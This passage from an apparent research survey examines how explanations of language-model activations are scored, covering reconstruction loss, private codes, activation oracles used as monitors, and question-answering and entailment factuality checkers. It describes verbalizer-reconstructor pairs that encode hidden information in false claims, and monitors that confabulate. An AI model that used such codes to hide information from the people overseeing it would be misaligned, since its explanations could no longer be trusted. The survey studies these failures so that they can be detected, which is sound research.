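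The same researchers also ended every warm-start description with a useless sentence, "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." It disappeared from the explanations within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. The sentence took up space in explanations limited to 150 tokens and gave the reconstructor no information about the activation. So training removes words that carry no information, but it had no comparable effect on false statements, which could stay as long as they were informative.

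### Private codes

A verbalizer and a reconstructor that train together could go further and develop their own code. Dingeto calls a false claim a private code when the reconstruction depends on it and that dependence is specific to the pair. To look for these codes, Dingeto built small models that read stories generated from a template. Each story introduced a name, a place and an object early, and an activity and an ending later. The NLA received an activation from the middle of the story, before the activity and ending had appeared, so Dingeto knew exactly what the activation could contain.

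In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The NLA's explanation scored 0.94. Changing its claims one at a time gave these results:

| Claim in the explanation | True? | Loss when changed |
|---|---|---|
| The character is Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | No | 0.10 |
| She is carrying a mirror | No | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | No | 0.14 |
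| She finds a shell | No | 0.00 |

The reconstruction barely depended on the one true claim, but it did depend on three of the false ones. "Paint" is especially odd, because the model had not yet read what Mia would do. The word must have carried some other information about the activation. Dingeto found codes of this kind in all five standard training runs.

An independent reconstructor, trained without any of the pair's explanations, can expose these codes because it never learned that "market" stands for something else. When Dingeto switched to such a reconstructor, the share of grounded claims in the coded positions fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while most true claims that had been grounded stayed grounded. If the new reconstructor had simply been worse, the true claims would have lost their grounding too.

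Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude NLAs by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, which they took as evidence against such codes. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. But if "market" has come to stand for "forest", the French translation will contain "marché", and a reconstructor that can process French may decode that as "forest" too.

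Denamganaï ran a test that could detect this second kind of code in released NLAs. For each of roughly 95 real chatbot conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and eight false ones that differed from it in one or two details. A reconstructor turned the explanation and all nine accounts into activations, and Denamganaï ranked the accounts by how close their activations were to the explanation's. The reconstructor can come from a different NLA, because the explanation and the accounts all pass through the same one. On Qwen's explanations, a reconstructor from Gemma's NLA did no worse than Qwen's own, so there was no sign of a private code. On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor did better, at least when the true account kept its original wording, which suggests that Gemma's NLA has some private conventions.

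Neither NLA helped much in telling the true account from the false ones. On a scale where 0 is the result with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, ranking the accounts with the reconstructor gained about 18% for Qwen and at most 28% for Gemma. When the true account was paraphrased, the gain was not significant. Identifying which conversation an explanation came from was much easier, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen. The explanations identify a conversation without settling what happened in it. This is close to the distinction that Šekrst and Geld draw, though here both tasks concern the text. A language model that read the conversation itself gained 92–100%, so the false accounts were not too subtle to detect.

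### Why no reconstruction score is enough

Denamganaï also proves that no score based on the round trip, however high, can rule out a private code. Suppose an NLA has a perfectly honest verbalizer V and a reconstructor R. Let σ be any reversible rule for replacing one text with another, such as swapping "Oslo" and "Bergen" wherever they occur. A second NLA could have a verbalizer that applies σ to everything V writes and a reconstructor that undoes σ before applying R. Its round trip is R ∘ σ⁻¹ ∘ σ ∘ V, where ∘ means that the step on its right happens first. Since σ⁻¹ cancels σ, this equals the original round trip, R ∘ V, so both NLAs get the same score.

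Both NLAs therefore rebuild every activation equally well and have the same FVE, but a person reading the second would wrongly believe that the committee met in Bergen. A rule that replaced every true claim with a false one in this way would mislead the reader about all of them without changing the score. Even a perfect FVE doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true when read literally.

The proof concerns NLAs that could exist and, as Denamganaï notes, leaves open whether reconstruction and readability go together in the NLAs that training produces. The warm start and the penalty on drifting both favour ordinary English, and it would be strange for training to arrive at a systematic swap of Oslo and Bergen. The NLA with the false start is better evidence on this question. It was not a relabelled version of the normal NLA, but it shows that two real training runs can reach nearly the same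 FVE even when their explanations differ greatly in how true they are. The proof does not apply to an independent reconstructor, which does not undo σ. The swap would then change the score by an amount that depends on how well that reconstructor distinguishes Oslo from Bergen.

### A true distinction that earns nothing

False claims can score well, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that true information can also go unrewarded. In its example, activations point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1) with equal probability. The explanation "horizontal" is informative because it rules out up and down.

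The reconstructor has to answer with a single direction, a vector u of length 1. For an activation H, which also has length 1, the squared error is

‖H − u‖² = ‖H‖² + ‖u‖² − 2H·u = 2 − 2H·u.

Let μ be the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. The expected error is then 2 − 2μ·u, which is smallest when u points the same way as μ. The best possible loss is therefore

2 − 2‖μ‖.

Without an explanation, the four directions cancel out, so μ = 0 and the loss is 2. The explanation "horizontal" leaves left and right, which also cancel out, so the loss is still 2 and the verbalizer gains nothing. The explanation "right or up" also rules out two directions, but the average of the remaining two is (½, ½), which has length 0.71, so the loss falls to about 0.59. The reward depends on the average of the remaining possibilities, so two equally informative explanations can receive very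 different rewards.

Exact opposites are an extreme case, and real activations have thousands of dimensions, but the formula is general. A detail that narrows down the possible activations without moving their average cannot improve the best achievable score.

In Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues' solution, the reconstructor receives the explanation and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and has to remove the noise. Suppose the true direction is right, and that after noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 the reconstructor receives (0.55, 0.5). Right and up are now about equally likely, so the best estimate lies between them, near (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up, which moves the best estimate to about (0.91, 0) and reduces the error to below 0.01. The verbalizer's reward combines these errors over many noise levels, from nearly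 clean to almost pure noise. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" then receives a reward of about log 2, the value of halving the number of possibilities.

Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on three open models. A judge model answered questions about each source text using only the explanation (accuracy), and judge models also counted false or unsupported claims and writing defects:

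| Model | Training | Accuracy | Claims contradicted or unsupported | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA kept nearly all of the useful information and reduced false and unsupported claims by 9 to 17 percentage points, but most of its checkable claims were still false or unsupported. It also did slightly worse on some other tests. For example, the judge's score for predicting whether the model would answer or refuse fell from 73.6 to 69.6 on Apertus.

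It is also unclear why the method helps. The four-direction example explains why some true distinctions do not increase the standard reward, but not why a richer reward should discourage false distinctions. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA may still reward unsupported wording, and that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the improvement to the new reward alone. Denamganaï's proof applies here too, because a reconstructor that removes noise could undo a swap of Oslo and Bergen just as easily.

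### How far the comparison with ROUGE holds

Reconstruction scoring most resembles ROUGE when a single fact is changed. Replacing Oslo with Bergen barely lowers a ROUGE score, and in Dingeto's audit about 96% of such changes lowered the reconstruction score by no more than 0.02. Looking for a low score would therefore not find the wrong city with either method.

Reconstruction handles paraphrases clearly better than ROUGE. It kept 89% of its score when Dingeto reworded the explanations, while ROUGE penalizes new wording much like an error. In this respect, reconstruction is more like BERTScore. It can also give credit for information that is in the activation but not in the text, which a metric based on overlap with a source or reference text can't do.

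Reconstruction scoring differs from ROUGE in how words get their meaning. A person writes a ROUGE reference in ordinary English, so "Bergen" in a summary will never match "Oslo" in the reference, however much the summarizer is trained. A reconstructor learns what words stand for from the explanations it trains on, including the false ones. One of Dingeto's controls shows how far this can separate the score from the truth. When the reconstructor received the source text itself, which cannot be wrong about its own content, the score was 0.27, compared with 0.84 for explanations full of errors. Part of the difference arose because the reconstructor had learned to process explanations, not ordinary documents.

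Averaging over many texts partly fixes ROUGE's problems, but not FVE's. FVE is already an average over many activations, and it still gave the NLA with the false start nearly the same score as the normal one. FVE is more useful for following a single training run. As FVE rose in the Claude NLAs, results improved on tests of what the explanations reveal. Lek and colleagues saw the same on open models, where the share of false and unsupported claims also rose.

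## Asking questions of a summary or an explanation

A reconstruction score rates a whole explanation at once, which makes it hard to find the claim that is wrong. To check a summary's claim that the committee met in Bergen, a person could ask where it met, look for the answer in the minutes, and compare that answer with the summary. Around 2020, summarization researchers automated this process, and other researchers have since adapted it to explanations of activations.

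### From a summary to a score

*Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) describes five steps that most of these metrics follow. Suppose the summary is "The committee met in Bergen on 9 March and elected Ingrid Dahl as chair."

1. **Select answers.** A program picks out the names and noun phrases in the summary: "the committee", "Bergen", "9 March", "Ingrid Dahl" and "chair".
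2. **Write questions.** For each phrase, a model reads the summary and writes a question that the phrase answers. For "Bergen", it might write "Where did the committee meet on 9 March?"
3. **Filter.** A question-answering model answers the question from the summary. If it doesn't answer "Bergen", the program discards the question as badly written.
4. **Answer from the source.** The same model answers the question from the minutes and gets "Oslo".
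5. **Compare.** The program scores how similar the two answers are, then averages the scores over all the questions.

"Bergen" and "Oslo" share no words, so that question scores 0. If the other four questions score 1, the summary gets 0.8, compared with 0.93 from ROUGE-1. But something often goes wrong with the other four questions, so the actual score may not be 0.8.

Two early versions, QAGS and FEQA, appeared in 2020. QAGS answers each question twice, from the summary and from the source, and compares the two answers. FEQA compares the answer from the source with the phrase selected in step 1. Both test whether what the summary states is right. QuestEval, from 2021, also tests how much the summary left out, by writing questions about the source and answering them from the summary.

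### Which parts matter

Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, took this procedure apart. They used six collections of summaries that people had labeled as consistent or inconsistent with their sources, and measured how often a metric gave the right label, on a scale where guessing gets 50%. They named the best combination of parts QAFactEval, then changed one part at a time:

| Change to QAFactEval | Accuracy |
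|---|---|
| None | 77.5% |
| Other question-answering models | 75.7–77.4% |
| Answers must match exactly | 68.4% |
| No filter and no penalty for unanswerable questions | 67.4% |
| Weakest question writer | 67.0% |
| Questions about named entities only | 66.4% |

Results depended heavily on which model wrote the questions and surprisingly little on which model answered them. The best question writer produced long, clumsy questions that copied most of their words from the summary, such as "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?" It did better than models that wrote fluent English because the extra words helped the answering model find the right place in the source.

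The penalty for unanswerable questions also mattered. In the false summary of the committee minutes, Ingrid Dahl elected the committee as chair. The question for "Ingrid Dahl" is "Who elected the committee as chair?" The minutes contain no answer, but a model that has to give one may well pick "Ingrid Dahl", the only person mentioned. The false claim then passes because the answers match. QAFactEval avoids this by first checking whether the source answers the question, and scoring the phrase 0 if it doesn't.

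The penalty sometimes applies to true claims. One article reported that the band Twisted Sister would play two shows, and the summary read "The band will perform two shows." The model classified the question "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable, so this true statement scored 0.

On the test data, QAFactEval scored 77.8%, against 68.2% for QuestEval and 75.7% for the best metric that tests whether the source entails the summary. It did less well where summaries often invented content. On labels collected by Pagnoni and colleagues, its correlation with human judgements was 0.66 for CNN/DailyMail summaries but 0.32 for XSum, where nearly every summary contained an error. Explanations of activations are more like XSum summaries in how often they contain errors.

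### The right score for the wrong words

Kamoi and colleagues tested whether the procedure shows where the errors in a summary are, using summaries in which annotators had marked every false word. On all three sets of summaries, both QuestEval and QAFactEval were worse at finding the false phrases than a simple rule that marks a word as false if it does not occur in the source. Many researchers had assumed that the procedure could locate errors because it scores one phrase at a time, and some had used it to correct summaries automatically.

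The main reason is that questions repeat the summary's errors. A long question about the new chair might be "Who did the committee elect as chair when it met in Bergen on 9 March?" The minutes don't mention a meeting in Bergen, so a careful model will label the question unanswerable, and "Ingrid Dahl" scores 0 although she was elected. If "Bergen" appears in all the other questions too, every phrase in the summary scores 0. These scores correctly indicate that the summary is false, but they mark the true name and date as errors along with the city.

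For XSum summaries that contained errors, 93% of QAFactEval's questions repeated at least one word that the annotators had marked as invented. Such repetition also makes QAFactEval reject more true phrases. On CNN/DailyMail, it accepted 93% of true phrases when the question contained no errors copied from the summary, but 65% when the question repeated an invention. This doesn't hurt the score for the whole summary, because a summary with an error deserves a low score anyway.

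Shorter questions inherit fewer errors but can be ambiguous. For example, one summary correctly mentioned heavy rain in Cambridgeshire. The question "Where was there heavy rain?" has only one answer in the summary, but the article also mentioned rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire. A model answering from the article could reasonably name those counties instead, which would make "Cambridgeshire" look false.

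Questions written by people did not locate errors better than automatic ones, whatever their length. Annotators wrote 2,186 questions for 150 summaries, ranging from the shortest that made sense to ones that included almost a whole sentence. Choosing the best question for each phrase afterwards did help, but that requires knowing which phrases are false. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that better models won't fix the problem, and they recommend entailment instead. A question that repeats nearly the whole sentence is already close to an entailment test, but it adds a step that can go wrong.

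The problem is probably worse for explanations, because one sentence of an NLA explanation may contain several false details, and a question written from it will rarely be free of them. An unanswerability penalty would also mishandle claims about the model. It would mark claim (e), that the model suspects it is being tested, as an error whether or not it was true, because the committee minutes contain no answer to "What does the model suspect?" Researchers who test explanations have mostly worked in QuestEval's reverse direction, writing questions beforehand and checking whether someone who has only the explanation can answer them.

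### A judge that reads only the explanation

Lek and colleagues compared Flow-NLA with standard training using a judge model that worked this way, choosing each answer from a list. Some questions were about the topic or tense of the text the target model had read, or whether the text contained a certain name. For others, the judge had to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates, or predict whether the target model would answer a user, refuse, or ask for clarification.

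Given explanations from Anthropic's four released NLAs, the judge answered 79–86% of the questions about the text correctly and picked the right continuation 97–99% of the time. Yet 76–93% of the checkable claims in the same NLAs' explanations were contradicted or unsupported.

With multiple-choice questions, an explanation can get full credit for a false claim. Suppose a committee met in Oslo, but the explanation says it met in Bergen. If the judge reads the explanation and has to choose between Oslo, Nairobi and Lima, it will choose Oslo, the only Norwegian city on the list. The result depends heavily on the wrong answers offered. If the choice is between Oslo and Bergen, the same explanation leads the judge to choose Bergen.

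Lek and colleagues therefore added a harder test. They paired each text with one that used similar words, and wrote a question that the two texts answered differently. In their illustration, one text says that Alice lent Bob a book and the other that Bob lent Alice a book, and the question is who lent the book. The judge answers the question about the first text twice, once from that text's own explanation and once from the explanation of the other text, which serves as a hard negative. The score is

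log [ p(correct answer | own explanation) / p(correct answer | other explanation) ].

If both explanations convey only that someone lent a book, the judge gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and the score is log 1 = 0. If the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 with the right explanation and 0.1 with the wrong one, the score is log 9, or about 2.2.

Over 658 such pairs, the average score rose from 0.6–1.1 before the main training to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred steps. The ratio inside the logarithm therefore rose from about 2–3 to about 3–11. So the explanations contained information beyond the topic, and training increased it.

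The score can rise because the right explanation helps more or because the wrong one misleads more. Lek and colleagues separated the two effects by also having the judge answer without any explanation, and found that most of the rise came from the wrong explanation. Much of this imbalance follows from how the score is calculated. With two options, the judge starts with a probability of 0.5 on the correct answer. A good explanation can at most double that probability, which adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the score, but a misleading one can push it arbitrarily close to zero, so its contribution has no upper limit. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, the right explanation contributes 0.59 and the wrong one 1.61, although the two are equally informative about their own texts.

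The right explanation's contribution is easier to interpret. It grew from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49, meaning the judge's typical probability for the correct answer rose from 60–67% to 68–82%. That is useful evidence about a text, but it isn't strong enough to rely on for any single fact.

### Writing first, answering afterwards

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of question answering into the explanation method. In its system, AVPO, a verbalizer first tries to write out the text behind an activation, without being given any question. A separate, frozen model then answers questions using only what the verbalizer wrote.

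Each test text has one gist question and one detail question. For a passage about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, the gist question is about the passage's main point, and the detail question is about the event's number in its series. The verbalizer first learns to reproduce texts of up to 64 tokens from the activation at the last token. In a further round of training, it generates eight versions of each text and is rewarded for versions from which the frozen model can answer the questions. A smaller part of the reward depends on matching names and numbers.

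Zhao and colleagues compared AVPO with verbalizers trained to answer questions about an activation directly, including activation oracles. The AVPO rows here are for a small verbalizer based on Qwen3-4B, a different model from either of the two whose activations it describes:

| Target model | Method | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Activation oracle | 38.0% | 46.5% |
| | Best question-trained verbalizer | 45.4% | 53.1% |
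| | AVPO, reproduction training only | 34.6% | 43.3% |
| | AVPO, full training | 62.5% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Activation oracle | 45.0% | 54.2% |
| | Best question-trained verbalizer | 48.4% | 54.8% |
| | AVPO, reproduction training only | 36.3% | 46.0% |
| | AVPO, full training | 63.7% | 64.0% |

These are large gains, but the comparison somewhat favours AVPO because the same frozen model, Qwen3-32B, supplied the rewards during training and then answered and graded the test questions. Some of the "detail" questions are also easy. When one user requested a quiz made of Likert-scale questions, the detail question was what type of questions the quiz should include.

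In a second, stricter test, Zhao and colleagues used 250 one-sentence summaries of fictitious medical cases, each giving the patient's name, age, sex, main complaint and usually one other finding. AVPO recovered the correct name in 3% of cases, and the question-trained verbalizers did so in at most 9%. In the remaining cases, the question-trained verbalizers invented a name 87–99% of the time, compared with 10% for AVPO.

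This is probably because asking for the patient's name reveals that there is a patient, that the text names them, and what sort of word would make a good answer. A verbalizer that has learned to answer every question will produce a name. In AVPO, the explanation is written before the question is asked, and if it contains no name, the frozen model can decline to answer. On the main test with Llama, the activation oracle answered 99.9% of the questions, and the fully trained AVPO in the table answered 89%. Even before AVPO's preference training, invented names appeared in only 6% of the medical cases, which suggests that separating writing from answering made the difference, not the reward.

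### True accounts and near misses

A monitor usually has to decide between two accounts of the same event, such as whether a user asked about trademark or copyright, which is harder than answering questions about the topic. Denamganaï's lineups of one true and eight false accounts imitate this situation. Reconstructors did poorly on the lineups, but a better reader might get more from the same explanations, so Denamganaï also gave the explanations to a language model as a judge.

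Each account described one aspect of a conversation in a sentence or two, such as its topic or what the user asked for. To make sure the false accounts were false, Denamganaï kept one only if its new words were absent from the conversation and a model that had read the conversation picked the true account over it, whichever of the two came first. Both orders were tested because order strongly affected the model's choices. When it was shown two true accounts in both orders, it picked the same one only 28% of the time.

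A lineup can give away its true account even to a judge with no useful evidence. All the false versions are edits of the same original, and they may share a change that the original lacks. To measure this, Denamganaï ran the judge again with the explanation of a different conversation. With these mismatched explanations, the true account beat 56.3% of its rivals on average, compared with 61.5% when the judge had the right explanation of Qwen's activation. The gain is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect result:

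(0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563) ≈ 12%.

For Gemma, the gain was about 25%. Both are far below the 92–100% for a judge that read the conversation itself. Like the reconstructors, the judge was much better at telling conversations apart. Given Qwen's explanations, it ranked the right account above 86% of true accounts of other conversations.

No explanation could have beaten the conversation in this test. The model computes the activation from the conversation, and the verbalizer writes the explanation from the activation. Both steps can lose information about the conversation but can't add any. The lineups therefore measure only how much information these steps lose, and they can't reveal any advantage an NLA might have on questions about the model's own state. The near-perfect score from the conversation is also partly a result of how the test was constructed, since a judge with the same evidence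 had already removed the false accounts it found convincing.

Other methods of reading activations had similar trouble. Denamganaï asked an activation oracle for Gemma to "Describe this text" and passed its answer to the judge, which gained 19%. The logit lens, which lists the words the model's output stage would favour if it received the activation directly, gave the judge a gain of at most 7%. The oracle might do better with specific questions and with activations from the layers it was trained on.

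Denamganaï's results look much worse for NLAs than the hard-negative scores from Lek and colleagues, probably because Denamganaï's alternatives were closer to the truth. Two real texts with similar wording may differ in many ways, any of which could help a judge, whereas a false account with one altered claim differs from the true one only in that claim. Each conversation also had just one explanation, of an activation near the end, which may not have mentioned the disputed point. The low gains therefore reflect both explanations that got a detail wrong and explanations that left it out.

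### Questions put to an activation oracle

Activation oracles take questions directly, which makes them convenient to use but hard to evaluate. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the released oracles for Qwen3 models on tasks unlike their training. Many answers were too vague to be wrong. A model used as a grader rated roughly half of the oracle's answers about reasoning problems as vague or generic. When pressed for specifics, the oracles gave confident but made-up answers.

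In one test, the target model read an arithmetic problem, and the oracle had to predict its answer before the model had written anything. The question made it clear that the answer should be a number, but the oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. It often answered "10" or "12", even when the true answer was −8,369.

A correct answer can also be misleading. An oracle is trained mostly to predict the words near an activation, so it can often recover the nearby text and answer from that, which the critics call text inversion. Researchers want text inversion for claims (a), (b) and (c), which are about the committee minutes, but it is a problem for claim (d), that the model expects a list of colleagues next. An oracle that recovers "Dahl then thanked" can infer from those words that some names will probably follow, without detecting anything about what the model expects.

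To separate the two, the researchers looked at moments when a model had just written "Wait" and was about to change its approach to a problem. They altered the reasoning before that point, kept the words there the same, and checked whether the oracle's explanation changed to match. When it did, the oracle was mostly repeating a keyword from just before that point. In one case, the model had been checking a multiplication with an algebraic identity, and the researchers edited its reasoning to check the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed correctly, but the phrase "units digit" came immediately before the words it was reading.

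The oracle is also a capable language model with its own knowledge. If asked which Norwegian city the committee met in, it could answer "Oslo" because Oslo is the capital and the most likely guess. This confound appeared when the critics asked oracles about topics that Chinese models censor, such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. An oracle made from Qwen has Qwen's knowledge of these topics, and on some prompts it revealed more without any activations than with them. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues raised the general issue in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), which Lek and colleagues cite for the point that explanations can reflect the verbalizer's own knowledge.

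A simple control is to ask the same question without an activation, as the critics recommend, or with one from an unrelated text, as in Denamganaï's lineups. If the oracle still answers "Oslo", its answer is not evidence about the activation. A stronger test is to change Oslo to Bergen in the minutes, take a new activation, and check whether the answer changes to "Bergen". If it does, that would rule out a lucky guess, but not text inversion.

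Even the wording of a question affects the score. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) re-examined one of the critics' worst results, on detecting when a model had changed its answer to please the user. Oracles based on Qwen tended to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions whatever the activation. In a test of this kind, an oracle was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. But ranking the cases by the probability it gave to "Yes" put a case where "Yes" was correct above one where "No" was correct 83% of the time. The team also found that changing "sycophantic" to "somewhat sycophantic" in the question could easily move accuracy by 20 percentage points, while the ranking stayed fairly stable.

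So the activation did contain a signal, and the critics' result was too pessimistic about the oracle. But the result was fair for someone using the oracle as a monitor, who has to decide on each case and would see only "No"s. To use the ranking, they would first need to set a threshold using cases with known answers, and nobody has such cases for claim (e). A bias towards "No" also does not explain the repeated numbers in the arithmetic test.

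Bauer and colleagues also retrained the oracles and released AObench, a set of tests designed to limit text inversion. Their most effective change was to the training questions. A language model split a piece of the target model's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. This change raised the oracle's average AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. With their other changes, the score reached 0.435.

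The new questions made the oracle's answers more specific, but at first it also invented more. The later changes raised its hallucination score from 69% to 85% (higher means fewer inventions). Its score for avoiding vagueness rose from 0.08 to 0.21, which is still low. Bauer and colleagues warn that the model judges behind such scores are noisy and that several of the measures still depend on the prompt's wording.

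Another suggestion is to ask the same question repeatedly and trust only the answers that agree. On a version of the secret-word test, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Requiring at least eight of ten attempts to give the same word left only 19.4% of the cases, but the oracle was right in 94.3% of those. This method takes little compute and would remove many random guesses, but it would catch fewer habitual errors, such as those of an oracle that answers "12" to every arithmetic problem.

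### Where the missing fact went

As with claim (b), a wrong or missing city may be due to the activation or to the verbalizer. Zhao and colleagues point out that an oracle may also have read the activation correctly and then made a mistake in answering. AVPO's written text helps identify that last case. If the text contains "Oslo" and the frozen model answers "Bergen", the mistake is in the answering. If the text mentions no city, either the activation or the verbalizer could still be the cause.

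In the medical cases, the question-trained verbalizers gave the patient's sex correctly 99–100% of the time. AVPO after full training did so 70% of the time, no better than the frozen model with no text. Because the target model and the patients were the same, information about the patient's sex must have been available in the activations, but AVPO's text did not convey it. The trade-off for inventing fewer names was leaving out information that a direct question could retrieve.

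The missing information may also be in other activations. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to change its approach, and graded the answers out of 5. The average rose from 1.26 with only the last activation to 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens, which was higher than the average for a model that read the whole text.

Another way to look for a missing fact is to decode the activation without words. Denamganaï trained a linear probe to predict a numerical representation of the conversation from the activation, then used the prediction to rank the accounts in the lineups. This ranking gained 17%, but only 5% when the true account was reworded, which was not distinguishable from zero. With the exact representation instead, the gains were 81% and 60%, so the representation could distinguish many of the accounts. This suggests that the details were either missing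 from that activation or too hard for a simple probe to find. By contrast, when Denamganaï tested whether a hint had caused a model's answer, a probe found the information in the activation, but hardly any of it reached the explanations.

For claim (b), a researcher could train a probe to predict the city from activations on many texts about meetings. If the probe predicted Oslo from the activation at "thanked", then "Bergen" would be the verbalizer's error. If the probe couldn't identify a city, the question would stay open, because the activation might encode the city in a form the probe can't read.

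## Entailment: does the source support the sentence?

An entailment model compares two texts, called the premise and the hypothesis, without using questions. It estimates how likely the premise is to entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither. The committee minutes entail "The committee elected a chair", contradict "The committee met in Bergen", and are neutral about "Ingrid Dahl is a lawyer". These outcomes correspond to supported, contradicted and unsupported claims, but entailment models needed a lot of work before they were suited to checking summaries. Explanations of activations pose a further problem because it is unclear what to use as the premise.

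### Why the first attempt failed

By 2019, the best entailment models were nearly as accurate as people on standard tests made of short sentence pairs. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tried five such models on news summaries. Crowdworkers had found errors in 8%, 25% and 26% of the summaries from three systems. One summary announced that Prince George was due to give birth, when the article meant his mother. A summarizer can produce several candidate summaries of the same article, so Falke and colleagues used entailment to choose among them. For a summary with sentences s₁, …, sₙ, the score was

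(1/n) Σⱼ max P(d entails sⱼ),

where the maximum is over all sentences d in the article. One supporting sentence is enough, hence the maximum, but every summary sentence needs support, hence the average.

For 107 articles, the candidates included both correct and incorrect summaries. The summarizer's own first choice was wrong for 42.1% of these articles, and a random choice was wrong for about half. Choosing with an entailment model based on BERT reduced the errors to 28.0%. Two of the other models reduced errors slightly, and two increased them, including one that was 86% accurate on a standard entailment test. When Falke and colleagues tried one of the slightly helpful models on 100 new articles, the number of wrong summaries rose from 26 to 29, an increase that could be due to chance.

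A simpler test used 373 article sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. The best model preferred the incorrect sentence 32.4% of the time, compared with 16.1% for people. One article reported that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. According to the false summary, the house "was built for inspection". All five models gave this a probability of at least 96%.

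Falke and colleagues suggest two reasons: the models were trained on kinds of text other than news, and entailment models tend to rely on shared words. Nearly every word of the false summary appears in the article, so in cases like this the models were no better than ROUGE.

### Better training data and better-chosen premises

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, made training data by taking sentences from news articles and altering them by rule. They made true paraphrases by translating sentences into another language and back, and false sentences by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or by adding or removing "not". This produced about a million examples without human labeling. They then trained BERT to decide whether a sentence was consistent with a whole article, and called the result FactCC.

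On 503 hand-labeled sentences from real summaries, FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on supported sentences and on unsupported ones, so guessing gets 50%. The same BERT model trained on a standard entailment dataset got 51.5%. But on the sentence pairs from Falke and colleagues, FactCC ranked the incorrect sentence higher 30.0% of the time, only slightly less often than the best earlier model.

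FactCC's rules are part of the reason. They replace a name with another from the same article, and they treat people, places and institutions as one group. Given the committee minutes, the program could produce "The committee met in Ingrid Dahl on 9 March", but never "The committee met in Bergen", because the minutes don't mention Bergen. Most false claims in NLA explanations are more like the Bergen sentence, because they fit the context without appearing in it. Tam and colleagues cite later work showing that rule-made errors differ from those of real summarizers. Kryściński and colleagues found that most of FactCC's remaining mistakes involved common sense, which is hard to turn into a rule.

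FactCC was more useful as an aid to human annotators. A second version highlighted the relevant words in the article and the suspect words in the summary. With the highlights, annotators worked 21% faster and agreed with each other more, though agreement was still low (0.25, up from 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

SummaC, a later method, went back to comparing single sentences because long premises can mislead an entailment model. In one example, a summary of a short article about Arcadia Planitia, a region of Mars, ended with the unsupported claim that the region's strange shapes made it ideal for future missions. Given the whole article and the whole summary, an entailment model put the probability of entailment at 0.91. When it compared the summary's last sentence with each sentence of the article separately, the highest probability was 0.02. The basic version of SummaC finds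 the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence and averages the results. Falke and colleagues used the same rule with an older entailment model.

A single sentence can also be too short to serve as the premise. "The new chair then thanked someone" follows from the committee minutes only if the premise includes both the election and the words "Dahl then thanked". *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) describes a compromise that ranks the document's sentences by how strongly each entails the claim, then adds them to the premise one at a time.

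The claim can also be divided, into the grammatical links between its words. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) describes a model that tests these links. In the Fraser example, this model would have to judge the link between "built" and "inspection", which is false even though both words are in the article. The model came close to human performance on the sentence pairs from Falke and colleagues.

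### A small checker and a harder test

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a checker trained on subtler errors. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. For "Ingrid Dahl chairs the committee", the two sentences might be "The committee elected its longest-serving member as chair" and "Dahl has served on the committee the longest". GPT-4 then writes a document that includes both. A second, nearly identical document omits one of them, so it no longer supports the claim. Other examples come from real documents with single sentences removed. About 14,000 of these examples, plus 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, were enough to train a model with 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

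The same work introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten collections of claims that people have checked against documents. Language models wrote most of the claims, in summaries, answers to questions and other texts. The comparison below includes AlignScore, an earlier checker trained on 4.7 million examples.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost of running the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |
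| MiniCheck | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| SummaC, basic version | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | $1.87 |

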